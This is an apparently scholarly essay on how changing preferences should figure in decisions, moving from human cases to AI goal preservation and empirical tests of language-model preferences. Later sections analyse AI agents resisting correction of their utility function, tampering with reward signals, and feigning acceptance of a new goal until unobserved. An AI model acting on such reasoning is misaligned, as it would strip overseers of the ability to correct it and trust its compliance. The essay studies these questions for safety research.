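Averaging people's utilities can favour an option that none of them prefers. Two friends, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biopic or a political drama. Maura gives a biopic 3 and a drama −5, Noni gives them the reverse, and both give staying at home 0. Each is 75 per cent sure that it is the kind of film she likes, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. But their average utility is −1 for either kind of film, which favours staying at home. If the outcome is described only as "seeing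 *Washington*", however, each gives it 1 and the average favours going. A person's successive selves can disagree in the same way. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in so much detail that any further detail would make no difference to any self. This makes the answer definite, but it is hard to do for someone who doesn't yet know what she will come to care about.

### Putting the selves on one scale

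Averaging the selves' utilities makes sense only if they are on the same scale. The selves' preferences do not determine a common scale, because each self's zero and unit are arbitrary.

Harsanyi suggested that one person could compare other people's utilities by imagining being each of them in various situations. Pettigrew doubts that this works between selves, because a future self with very different values may be particularly hard to imagine. The zero–one rule instead assigns utility 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise his utility for a lemon ice cream just by imagining ever worse outcomes, since each new worst outcome moves the ice cream closer to 1.

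A more promising method uses two outcomes as fixed points. Suppose Aneri's relationship with her sister will matter equally to her in either job. On her present scale, losing touch with her sister is 0 and staying close is 8. On the scale used for her police self, these outcomes are 20 and 60. Subtracting 20 and dividing by 5 converts the second scale to the first. If her police self gives a police career 70 and a conservation career 25, these become 10 and 1. The method requires knowing that her feelings for her sister have stayed the same, and her preferences at either time cannot establish this. Pettigrew settles on a variant that matches intervals between outcomes.

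Pettigrew uses the converted numbers for Aneri. Her present self values a police career at 3 and a conservation career at 5. Her values will not change if she goes into conservation, but if she joins the police, her future self will value that career at 10. Pettigrew leaves out her past selves for simplicity. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, the police career is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5.

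| Weight of present self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Police |

The formula matches the present-aim theory when all the weight is on present preferences, and Bykvist's view when all of it is on future ones.

Aneri may also be unsure whether police work would change her. If it didn't, the career would be worth only 3 to her at both times. Suppose she gives equal weight to both selves and p is the probability that her values change. The police career then has an expected value of 6.5p + 3(1 − p), so she should choose it only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

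Much therefore depends on how she sets the weights. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Pettigrew follows Parfit in giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values. Past selves can also get some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. This offers a way to resist the complacency pill, since a self with hardly any of one's present values would count for little. But Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few strict limits on the weights, and Strohmaier and Messerli worry that the weights may remain too indefinite to guide a choice. For example, Aneri could reasonably use either 0.6 or 0.8, which lead to different careers.

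### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

The calculation assumes that Aneri can estimate how she would value a police career. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that for some choices this is impossible. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is typically both.

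People usually assess a possible future by imagining what it would be like to live it. Paul argues that a woman without children cannot do this for parenthood, because she does not know what being a parent is like and cannot tell how her preferences will change. She therefore cannot assign parenthood a reliable utility, or say whether having a child has a higher expected utility than not having one.

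Pettigrew replies that she can treat the missing utility as another uncertainty. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with made-up figures. Suppose 40 per cent of parents who used to be like her give parenthood a utility of 2 and the other 60 per cent give it 4. Its expected utility for her is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, which she can compare with her utility for remaining childless. She can therefore estimate how much she would value parenthood without knowing how it feels. Isaacs points out that this again requires a common scale, this time between different people.

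Paul answers that statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how this woman would respond. More importantly, Paul thinks a choice based on statistics would not be authentic, because an authentic choice involves imagining one's own future. Paul suggests that the woman should instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

The complaint about coarse evidence applies to many ordinary choices too. Strohmaier and Messerli cite a comparison of existing studies by Messerli and a colleague, which found that people mispredicted their future happiness about equally often for transformative and other experiences. The complaint about authenticity is harder to test, but it also counts against Paul's own proposal because, as Strohmaier and Messerli observe, a woman who chooses for the sake of discovery has not imagined the life she is choosing either.

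### Big decisions and aspiration

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 article "Big Decisions" discusses choices, such as whether to marry or emigrate, that change a person's core beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. The person knows this when she chooses, and the life she rejected stays on her mind afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could make such a decision by the ordinary standards of rational choice, because the person has different standards before and after it.

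Pettigrew attributes to her something close to the view that people should go by their higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. This view works well for his example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang admires his friend Gail's attitude and would gradually pick it up from her, so he has a reason to spend more time with her.

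However, higher-order preferences can change too. Someone may be glad that she prefers a life without children, then have a child and be equally glad that she prefers being a parent. Pettigrew also denies that higher-order preferences have any special authority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes she enjoyed Handel could learn to like Handel, or she could decide that the wish is snobbish and drop it.

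Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire new values by working towards them gradually rather than by making one big decision. A student might take a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, though at first she has to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. She isn't listening just for the chocolate, but she can't yet listen out of a love of music. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which she recognises as an incomplete grasp of the reason she will have if she succeeds.

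An aspirant defers to her future self as a beginner defers to an expert, because she thinks that self will see something she cannot yet see. This describes the music student better than a weighted average of her present and future preferences does. It doesn't fit Aneri, who has no reason to think that joining the police would give her a better understanding of conformity. Deference also can't show by itself that a value is worth acquiring, since a cult recruit could defer to his future self in the same way.

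### Whether the average is a new fixed function

Pettigrew notes that if all of a person's selves count equally, the utilities she uses to make decisions never change, even though her values do. Another of his examples illustrates this. Fernando's pension scheme offers him the option of irrevocably committing 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He likes the idea now, but knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. The utilities in the first two rows below are invented.

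| | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Utility before retirement | 10 | 4 |
| Utility after retirement | 4 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 7 | 6 |
| Average before retirement, with 0.75 on the present self | 8.5 | 5 |
| Average after retirement, with 0.75 on the present self | 5.5 | 7 |

With equal weights, Fernando favours charity at both ages and has no need to bind himself. If he gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is deciding, his ranking reverses when he retires. He would therefore pay now to bind himself, and like the Russian nobleman he could lose money through foreseeable changes of mind. Weights based on connectedness to the present self have the same effect, because the present self keeps changing. Pettigrew accepts this and argues that being open to such losses does not make a person irrational.

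If the weights do not depend on the date of the decision, the result is a form of state augmentation. One function assigns a number to each complete life, and the description of a life includes the person's values while living it. Bricker's and Bykvist's measures are also fixed functions of this kind, but they are not meant to represent what the agent wants. Bricker acknowledges that his combined ranking may not match the person's preferences at any time in her life.

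A person can also change her mind about the weights. At 20, Aneri might give 0.9 to whichever self is deciding, and at 60 she might think that all her selves should count equally. To average these two views, she would need further weights, and she might change her mind about those too. One way to stop the regress is to hold that rationality determines the correct weights, but Pettigrew thinks that it leaves them largely open. Another is to use whatever weights she accepts when she chooses, which a defender of time-slice rationality could welcome. Her future preferences would then count only as much as she now thinks they should, much as in Parfit's present-aim theory.

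## Why an agent with a fixed utility function would protect it

Pettigrew lets Aneri give weight to the values she will have later, but an agent that maximises one fixed utility function gives its later preferences no weight of their own. If it expects them to change, it considers only what it will do after the change and how good that will be according to its current function. In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would therefore protect their utility functions from modification.

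### The argument for goal preservation

A sufficiently capable machine could change its own software. Omohundro treats such a change as an action like any other, which the agent takes if it raises expected utility. A faster search algorithm would help a chess program in every later game. A new utility function would also affect everything the program did later, but the program would then pursue a different goal. That future is usually worse according to the function the program has when it decides, so it declines the change and tries to stop people from making it.

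In the best-known illustration, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi wants people to live, and he can see that he will commit murders if he takes the pill, so he refuses. He would approve of the murders by then, but that does not count in the pill's favour. The woman who could take a pill to make tap water delicious would refuse for the same reason if she went by her present tastes.

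*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave about the paper, describes an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them at an arsonist's suggestion. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines someone trying to make a chess robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would play less chess under the new function, even though that function would still favour chess.

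The agent keeps its goal because doing so helps achieve it, just as someone buys paint in order to paint a wall. The argument does not assume that the agent is attached to its goal or has a separate wish to stay the same. Because this reasoning hardly depends on what the goal is, Omohundro expects it to apply widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included it in a broader thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different ends will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

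Omohundro also expects such agents to study themselves. A system's goals may be implicit in a complicated program, and the system could change them by accident while improving something else. It therefore has a reason to work out what its goals are, and to record them explicitly, before it modifies itself.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees how a new utility function would change its behaviour, and that it judges that behaviour by the old function.

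### Three ways of scoring the future

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument in 2016 and examined what happens without these assumptions. At each step of their model, the agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses its utility function for the next step onward, which can be the one it already has. Each function gives every step a utility from 0 to 1, which can depend on anything that has happened except earlier rewrites of the utility function. The model lets the agent make any rewrite at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. If an agent with this much freedom leaves its function alone, one with fewer opportunities should too.

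One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program, which sends back a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's utility at each step is the reward it receives. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that would respond differently to this opportunity. In the formulas below, Q is the value of an action, which combines a move and a choice of utility function, and E is the expected value. The history h runs to the end of the present step, uₜ is the agent's present utility function, uₜ₊₁ is the one it selects, and V is the value of everything after this step.

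A hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have after that step:

Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h)].

An ignorant agent scores the whole future by its present function, and assumes that its present policy, π, will go on choosing its actions:

Q = E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h, π)].

A realistic agent also scores the whole future by its present function, but it predicts its actions from πₜ₊₁, the policy it will follow once it has the new function:

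Q = E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h, πₜ₊₁)].

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent playing properly expects a utility of 0.6 per step. After the rewrite, every move would be equally good by the new function, so the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the old function. As in the café example, a constant amount per step is worth a total of ten times that amount.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
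|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts the 1s that its new function would give. The ignorant agent expects to play as well as ever, so it expects the rewrite to make no difference. The realistic agent foresees that it would play carelessly and uses its present function to measure the loss. The figure of 1 for rewriting assumes that its play gets worse immediately. If it still makes a good move during the step in which it rewrites itself, rewriting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, which is much less than 6.

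People can reason in all three ways too. The woman in the café reasons like an ignorant agent if she uses the ordinary Bellman equation when her taste is about to flip, and like a realistic agent when she corrects the calculation. Someone who takes the tap-water pill because she will enjoy the water more reasons like a hedonistic agent.

### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, any policy that always selects the utility function giving 1 is optimal, whatever moves it makes. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and these policies are worth exactly that. The result also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour, so it does not depend on the agent failing to predict its own careless play.

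It is less clear what a hedonistic agent would do after the rewrite. At worst, it would care only about surviving to collect more 1s and would try to stop anyone from restoring the old function. Or it might not mind if someone switched it off. Everitt and colleagues do not work out when each outcome would occur.

An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in whether they rewrite its utility function. It has no reason to rewrite the function or to avoid rewriting it, so the main danger is accidents. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it calculates value as if it will keep choosing well whatever happens to its hardware. Engineers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they treat the agent and its environment as separate. But an agent could understand how its software works and still be ignorant in this sense if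 the quantity it maximises doesn't take that knowledge into account.

The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports Omohundro. If such an agent starts with a best policy, at every later step it will act as well as that policy would have, judged by its original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent could switch to a policy that would choose badly after some observation it might make next. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so switching has a lower expected utility than keeping its present policy. The agent therefore doesn't switch, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

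The theorem allows some rewrites. A realistic agent can replace its program with a faster one that makes the same choices, and it may change how it would act in situations it will never reach. Its designers do not have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty could discourage useful changes as well as harmful ones.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already concluded that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard's proof shows only that at least one best policy makes no modifications. This is also true of ignorant agents, which value keeping and changing their utility function equally. Their newer theorem covers all of a realistic agent's best policies.

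Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is almost tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they maximise it. The three theorems are useful together because they show that goal preservation depends on how an agent scores the future. Even if all three agents are equally intelligent and start with the same utility function, only the one that scores the future realistically has a reason to protect that function.

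Protecting the function does not guarantee the behaviour its designers wanted. The chess agent's function counts the reward it receives, so even a realistic agent might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. Omohundro describes a similar robot, which has a function that refers to an internal counter of games won and increases the counter directly. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the agent's model of the world instead of by its observations. For example, Hibbard cares about the happiness of the dogs Hibbard owns, and believes they are resting in the kitchen, though they are out of sight and silent. Watching a film changes what Hibbard sees and hears but not this belief about the dogs, so it is no substitute for looking after them.

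### The costs of a protected goal

A realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a correct one. If the designers find an error in the original function and try to fix it, the agent will expect the correction to reduce its utility as measured by the original function, so it will resist. The change they want may be small, as in the checkers example. AI researchers call a system's willingness to let people correct it "corrigibility", and Everitt and colleagues list its absence as the first drawback of realistic agents.

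Another drawback concerns machines meant to learn what to value. Suppose a household assistant starts with a function that rewards tidiness, and its designers intend to replace this function as the owner explains what she wants. A later function that tolerates clutter would lead to a future that scores lower under the first function, so a realistic assistant would rewrite itself to stop learning.

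In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) explains why designers cannot avoid the problem by giving the agent no starting values. An agent without values would have no motive to do anything, including learn. But most starting values give the agent a reason to prevent further changes to them. The problem is worse if the agent learns while it works, because its current values then influence the actions that determine what it learns. For example, the assistant could influence the owner's answers by asking about her wishes only when she has just tripped over something.

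A designer could instead give the assistant one permanent function that rewards it for satisfying the owner's wishes, whatever they are. Learning that she likes clutter would change the assistant's beliefs but not its function, just as news about the weather can change how someone feels about a holiday in Florida without changing what they want from a holiday. The assistant would have no reason to resist this kind of learning. But it would still protect the function itself, including any mistake in how the designer defined the owner's wishes.

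Exploration causes a similar difficulty. Designers often make a learning agent try some actions at random so that it doesn't settle too early on false beliefs about its surroundings. Random actions usually lower expected utility as the agent currently estimates it, so a realistic agent may remove random exploration from its own program.

### The timing problem

Omohundro's argument implies that a rational agent makes a mistake if it gives up a goal for no benefit. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to agents with almost any ends, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal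 does not violate means-rationality.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints all day without pressing the button, and the next day she leaves the wall half finished. She works towards the goal while she has it and stops only after she has lost it. Southan and colleagues argue that there is no time at which she fails to achieve a goal she has.

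They claim only that it would not be instrumentally irrational for an agent to give up a goal. They do not predict that AI systems will do so, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

Southan and colleagues consider the objection that Marian makes her mistake today, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one unless she presses it. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure one will lack the means to an end, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. In that case the failure comes only after the goal has gone, so the agent never fails to achieve a goal it has at the time.

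This exception is hard to defend, because means-rationality concerns the steps a person takes towards an end before she succeeds or fails. A woman who wants a friend to inherit her house but never gets round to writing a will is irrational while she is alive, even though the house goes to someone else only after her death, when she no longer wants anything. The criticism of Marian does not require her preferences to stay the same over time either. It compares her present choice with her present goal, so even a defender of time-slice rationality could accept it.

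Southan and colleagues intend their argument about timing to cover agents that look far ahead as well as short-sighted ones. If the chess agent cared about nothing beyond the present step, it could make a good move, rewrite its function and lose nothing, since the careless play would start at the next step. But for any discount factor γ, the loss is 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 when γ is 0 and 4.5 when γ is 0.9, so an agent that gives any weight to the next step has a reason to refuse.

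A better defence of their view is that someone can have a goal without caring what happens after they lose it. Bricker's diner wants dessert only on the assumption that he will still want it after the meal. If Marian wants a blue wall only for as long as she goes on wanting it, losing the goal does her no harm and she has no reason to press the button. Gandhi, by contrast, wants people to live whether or not he will still care about them.

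Because of the timing problem, Omohundro's argument does not apply to every agent that one could describe as having goals, but it does apply to the agent in the fixed-reward-function model. A realistic agent uses its present function to evaluate the whole future, including the part in which it would have a different function, and abandoning the goal scores badly by the present function.

### Desires chosen at random

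Even if some agents would protect their goals, most possible agents might not. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests how common goal protection would be by imagining an intelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Sia gives every possible world a number for how well that world satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it by the same amount.

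Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, when Sia makes a single decision between two acts, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. The result is different when Sia first decides whether to change its desires and then makes another choice.

Suppose Sia will later make either paperclips or staples, and cares only about which it makes. If it changed its desires, it would make staples. There is an even chance that it already prefers staples, in which case it is indifferent to the change. Otherwise it prefers paperclips and wants to keep its desires. Keeping them is never worse and is better half the time.

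Sia might also care about the change itself, and could even like it. Gallow finds that Sia would still be more likely to keep its desires than to change them. If Sia keeps them, it can choose between two outcomes, making paperclips or making staples with its old desires. If it changes them, the only outcome is making staples with its new desires. When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia keeps its desires with a probability of two thirds. With ten products instead of two, the probability would be ten elevenths.

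This calculation assumes that Sia is a sophisticated chooser, which predicts what it will do later and takes that as given. A resolute Sia could change its desires and still carry out a plan to make paperclips. It would have four plans to choose from, two that keep its desires and two that change them. Each plan would be equally likely to be best, so Sia would be no more likely to keep its desires than to change them.

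Gallow counts Sia as biased towards a choice if Sia is more likely to make it than if all the available choices were equally likely, so the bias may be slight. A bias against changing desires is also different from a bias towards continuing to have them, because an agent that lets itself be destroyed loses its desires without changing them. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases Sia does have give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines are likely to cause a catastrophe.

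The random draw is also an unrealistic way to choose desires. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will probably value a world with one more paperclip almost equally, but in Gallow's model the two values are unrelated. Gallow also sets aside the possibility that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. The model shows that a bias towards keeping one's desires can exist even when nothing is known about what they are, but because of these simplifications, its probabilities of two thirds and ten elevenths do not estimate how often real machines would protect their goals.

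### When changing a goal serves it

Realistic agents keep their goals because this usually gets them more of what they want. In some situations, changing their goals would get them more of it, and then the same reasoning favours the change.

Gallow gives an example with two buttons. Sia's only goal is to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it gives Sia the goal of pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing the right button restores the original goal. If Sia starts with the left button, it will alternate between the two, and after ten presses it will have pressed the left one five times. Sia could keep its original goal by pressing only the right button, but then it would never press the left one.

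Omohundro's 2008 talk describes three exceptions, which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere in the physical world. One is a function that refers to itself. For example, an agent might want to maximise the time during which its stored function has the value zero, and the best way to do that is to replace it. Another is that an agent might delete part of a very large function to save space, if it thinks it will never need that part. Omohundro considers these two cases unlikely.

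The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. Suppose a rival can take resources from an agent, so that the agent loses 3 and the rival gains 3. If the agent then retaliated, it would lose another 1 and the rival would lose 5. Under its original utility function, the agent would not retaliate, because it would lose 4 instead of 3. A rival who knows this will take the resources. But if the agent gives itself a strong desire for retribution and proves this to the rival, the rival can expect to end up 2 worse off by attacking. The agent then keeps its resources and may never have to act on its new desire.

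Omohundro's 2013 article adds cases in which an agent accepts a change as part of a bargain. A system that has become very poor might adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products in return for money. One that has lost a war might accept a function that keeps some of its original goals, if the alternative is destruction. A criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation", adding respect for the law to its utility function to avoid imprisonment.

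The chess agent can calculate when to accept such a bargain. Suppose its operators threaten to shut it down unless it adopts a function that values checkers as much as chess. If it accepts, it will spend half its time on chess, which its original function values at 3 instead of 6. That function values being shut down at 0. If p is the probability that the operators would carry out the threat, refusing has an expected value of 6(1 − p). The agent should accept if p is more than one half, because refusing is then worth less than 3.

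The operators have a reason to demand a new function instead of a promise, because an agent that only promised to play checkers would go back to playing chess all the time once the threat had passed. After a real change, the agent would want to play both, and it would have the same reason to protect its new function as it had to protect the old one. But the operators would need a way to check that the change was real, because the agent would do better by its original function if it pretended to accept the change and waited until nobody was watching.

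## Whether trained AI systems have fixed goals

Omohundro's chess agent protects its utility function because it already has one and scores the whole future by it. In his argument, Omohundro starts with such an agent and does not explain how training would produce it. In 2022, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked why so many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to have a single ultimate goal that nothing inside the system can revise.

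### The wrapper

The design that nostalgebraist questioned has two layers. The inner layer contains abilities such as playing chess, proving theorems and working out what people think, each of which can be used to pursue a subgoal, such as winning the game. The outer layer, the "wrapper", is a loop with a fixed goal that selects which ability to use and when. Nothing that happens in the inner layer can change that goal.

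A wrapper is an outer layer that holds a system's fixed goal, while all of the system's skill lies in the inner layer. If a machine built to make paperclips wins at chess, it wins because of its chess ability, and its goal of making paperclips contributes nothing to its moves. People became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and they often welcome changes in their goals. A capable machine might likewise be unsure about morality and open to persuasion. Machines with wrappers would be much more dangerous, as nostalgebraist argued in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022).

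Lacking a wrapper does not make a machine safe, though. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Donald Hobson imagined a machine that maximises paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on maximises staples. Its goal can change, but not in response to moral argument.

As with the tap-water pill, a single fixed function could cover both stages. But a machine using it would have no reason to avoid walruses if staples were as easy to make as paperclips.

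### Whether shifting goals would settle down

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied that a system's goals may start out unstable and become more stable. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want very different things, and each wastes effort undoing what the other has done. Once human Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Or the two can agree to become one agent that pursues a compromise, which may give both of them more than the struggle does.

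Alice is in much the same position as the Russian nobleman, except that she can rewrite herself instead of signing a contract. The argument works only if each Alice cares what happens while the other is in charge. If the werewolf wants only to hunt tonight, she gains nothing from a compromise about next month. The two also need a way to make their bargain permanent, because human Alice can't rely on a promise that the werewolf can break at the next full moon. Finally, each self has a partner to bargain with because Alice alternates between the same two sets of goals, whereas an agent whose values keep changing to new ones has no such partner. That agent could still try to freeze its current goals, but it has a reason to do so only if it judges the future by them.

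Even where the argument holds, it leaves open which goal will become permanent. Bensinger notes that an agent's successive selves can all agree that stability would be best while disagreeing about whose goal should last.

In the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, Vladimir Nesov argued that fixed goals could arise indirectly. He agrees that human values do not have the wrapper form, and the first advanced machines might not either. But he expects such machines eventually to build others that do, because a single-minded agent would use the universe's resources most efficiently. This assumes that the first machines would care about efficiency on that scale and would be willing to commit everything to a goal they could no longer revise.

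### Whether training produces a wrapper

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay written in reply to such doubts, argues that fixed goals come from training. Training repeatedly adjusts a system to score better on some reward function R. Good habits are enough in simple environments, and a calculator needs no goals at all, but any fixed set of habits will fail somewhere in environments that vary widely. The essay concludes that only a system that pursues R itself will do well everywhere, so training will push towards such a system. Training will also remove any other goal, because pursuing it would sometimes reduce the system's reward.

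A critic in the exchange below the essay replies that a high score does not reveal a system's goal. A system that has a different goal, X, and understands that it is in training can pursue R for the time being and score just as well, so its score gives no basis for correcting it. This objection does not rule out the wrapper, since X could be the system's only goal. It shows only that a fixed goal need not be the one the engineers rewarded.

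The same critic also doubts that training must lead to a wrapper. If every counterexample is dismissed because the training was not varied enough, the claim becomes true by definition. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they use their ability to plan for many other purposes. The essay replies that an ability to devise new strategies would first appear because it served R, and that training would have time to keep it roughly directed at R. The critic expects a system with that ability to escape further correction before training has finished directing it. Neither side has an experiment that settles which would happen first.

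A reward function does not simply pass into the system, because the learning algorithm uses only the numbers the function returns. Suppose a robot is trained to collect cans in a building where every shiny cylinder is a can. A function that rewards cans and one that rewards shiny cylinders return the same numbers for the same actions, so the algorithm makes the same adjustments in both cases. Two training runs with the same starting point and the same random choices would produce the same robot, whichever function the engineers had in mind. If the robot is then moved to a building full of chrome torches, which are shiny cylinders but not cans, its behaviour depends on the structure of its network and on what it happened to see in training. It may have learned only a habit of turning towards shiny things, rather than a goal.

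The fixed-reward-function account describes language models even less well, because developers do not train them on one reward function. They first train a model to predict text, then adjust it with examples and with rewards that differ from task to task.

Training can sometimes give a model a particular utility function accurately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an open model to choose between gambles according to a utility function with a known aversion to risk. The researchers recovered that function with high precision from the model's choices on menus it had never seen. Because these menus also consisted of gambles, the experiment does not show that the model would be equally cautious in other kinds of work.

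### Many values instead of one

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks a learning system has a spread of possible values rather than a definite list of goals. This spread depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system meets new situations. His example is a person with ordinary rules such as "don't steal" and "be nice" who considers utilitarianism because her rules don't settle which charity to support. She then looks for cases where it conflicts with her old rules, and restricts it, revises it or gives it up. Her existing values gave her a reason to take on a new one, whereas according to the standard argument for goal preservation, an agent has reasons to keep new values out.

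In the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, Alexander Turner, another AI researcher, gave the example of a parent who says she loves her child unconditionally, then realises that she would stop loving the child if a machine turned her brain into Napoleon's. Turner would say she has learned that this value operates only in some states of mind, not that the value has changed. He also asked why anyone should expect a trained network to have one goal that is active in every situation, when nobody seems to have observed such a goal.

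Dependence on the situation does not by itself refute the fixed-reward-function model, because a commuter with fixed preferences can still cycle on dry days and take the bus on wet ones. It does make the function more complicated, and a complicated enough function can fit any behaviour. Pope also thinks that a person's many values could negotiate a joint policy that maximises expected utility, which brings him closer to Bensinger than he first appears. They differ mainly over how early a system reaches that point and how much of the original variety in its values survives. Pope bases his confidence largely on an analogy with people, but a network's training differs from a human life in many ways.

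### Separating preferences from errors

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so the probability it gives each possible answer to a given text does not change over time. Its preferences can still vary with the text it is working from, or change if someone trains it further. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model's choices are consistent across questions and whether they carry over from one setting to another.

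*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. In one of them, a model playing with a partner receives 10 tokens each round and can put some into a common fund. Each token it contributes returns less than one token to the model but more than one to the two players together. A model that contributes little may care only about its own tokens, or it may have failed to foresee that a partner who copies its moves will contribute little in the next round.

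To tell these apart, Abels and colleagues estimated two sets of numbers together. The first is the weight a model places on its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the environment. The second describes how the model turns those weights into choices, including how far ahead it plans, how reliably it picks the better action and how often it chooses at random. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, so separating the two sets depends on assuming which errors are possible. For example, the method assumes that a model does not systematically do the worst thing by its own standards.

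The researchers also gave the models ten established tests of preference and five new ones, all made up of one-off choices. All three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in these tests, but almost none in all three games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the tests. A single function with fixed weights on earnings and the environment cannot describe both settings.

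Instructions also made a large difference. Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, so perfect obedience would have given it a weight of 1. The estimated weight averaged 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another. A statistical model fitted to choices in one game still helped predict choices in the others, so the weights capture something that persists across games.

### Whether one utility function fits a model's choices

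Much of this research responds to *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent values and that larger models have more coherent ones. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility, with some random variation around it, using the numbers that best reproduced the models' choices.

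These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the coffee drinker's. Some preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

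Preferences can be coherent in this sense without staying constant over time. Mazeika and colleagues also had models choose between $1,000 now and other sums delayed by up to 60 months, and found that GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic discount curve. If GPT-4o applied that curve again at each later date, its ranking of dated payments would sometimes reverse as the payments came closer, as a person's can.

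Later work casts doubt on how coherent models' choices are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models responded coherently to the economic content of the options, but that irrelevant features, such as an option's position in the list, also affected their choices.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika's statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average, 16 model configurations passed this test for 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, at 80.1 per cent. Size did not reliably help, but reasoning before answering improved all three sizes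 of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
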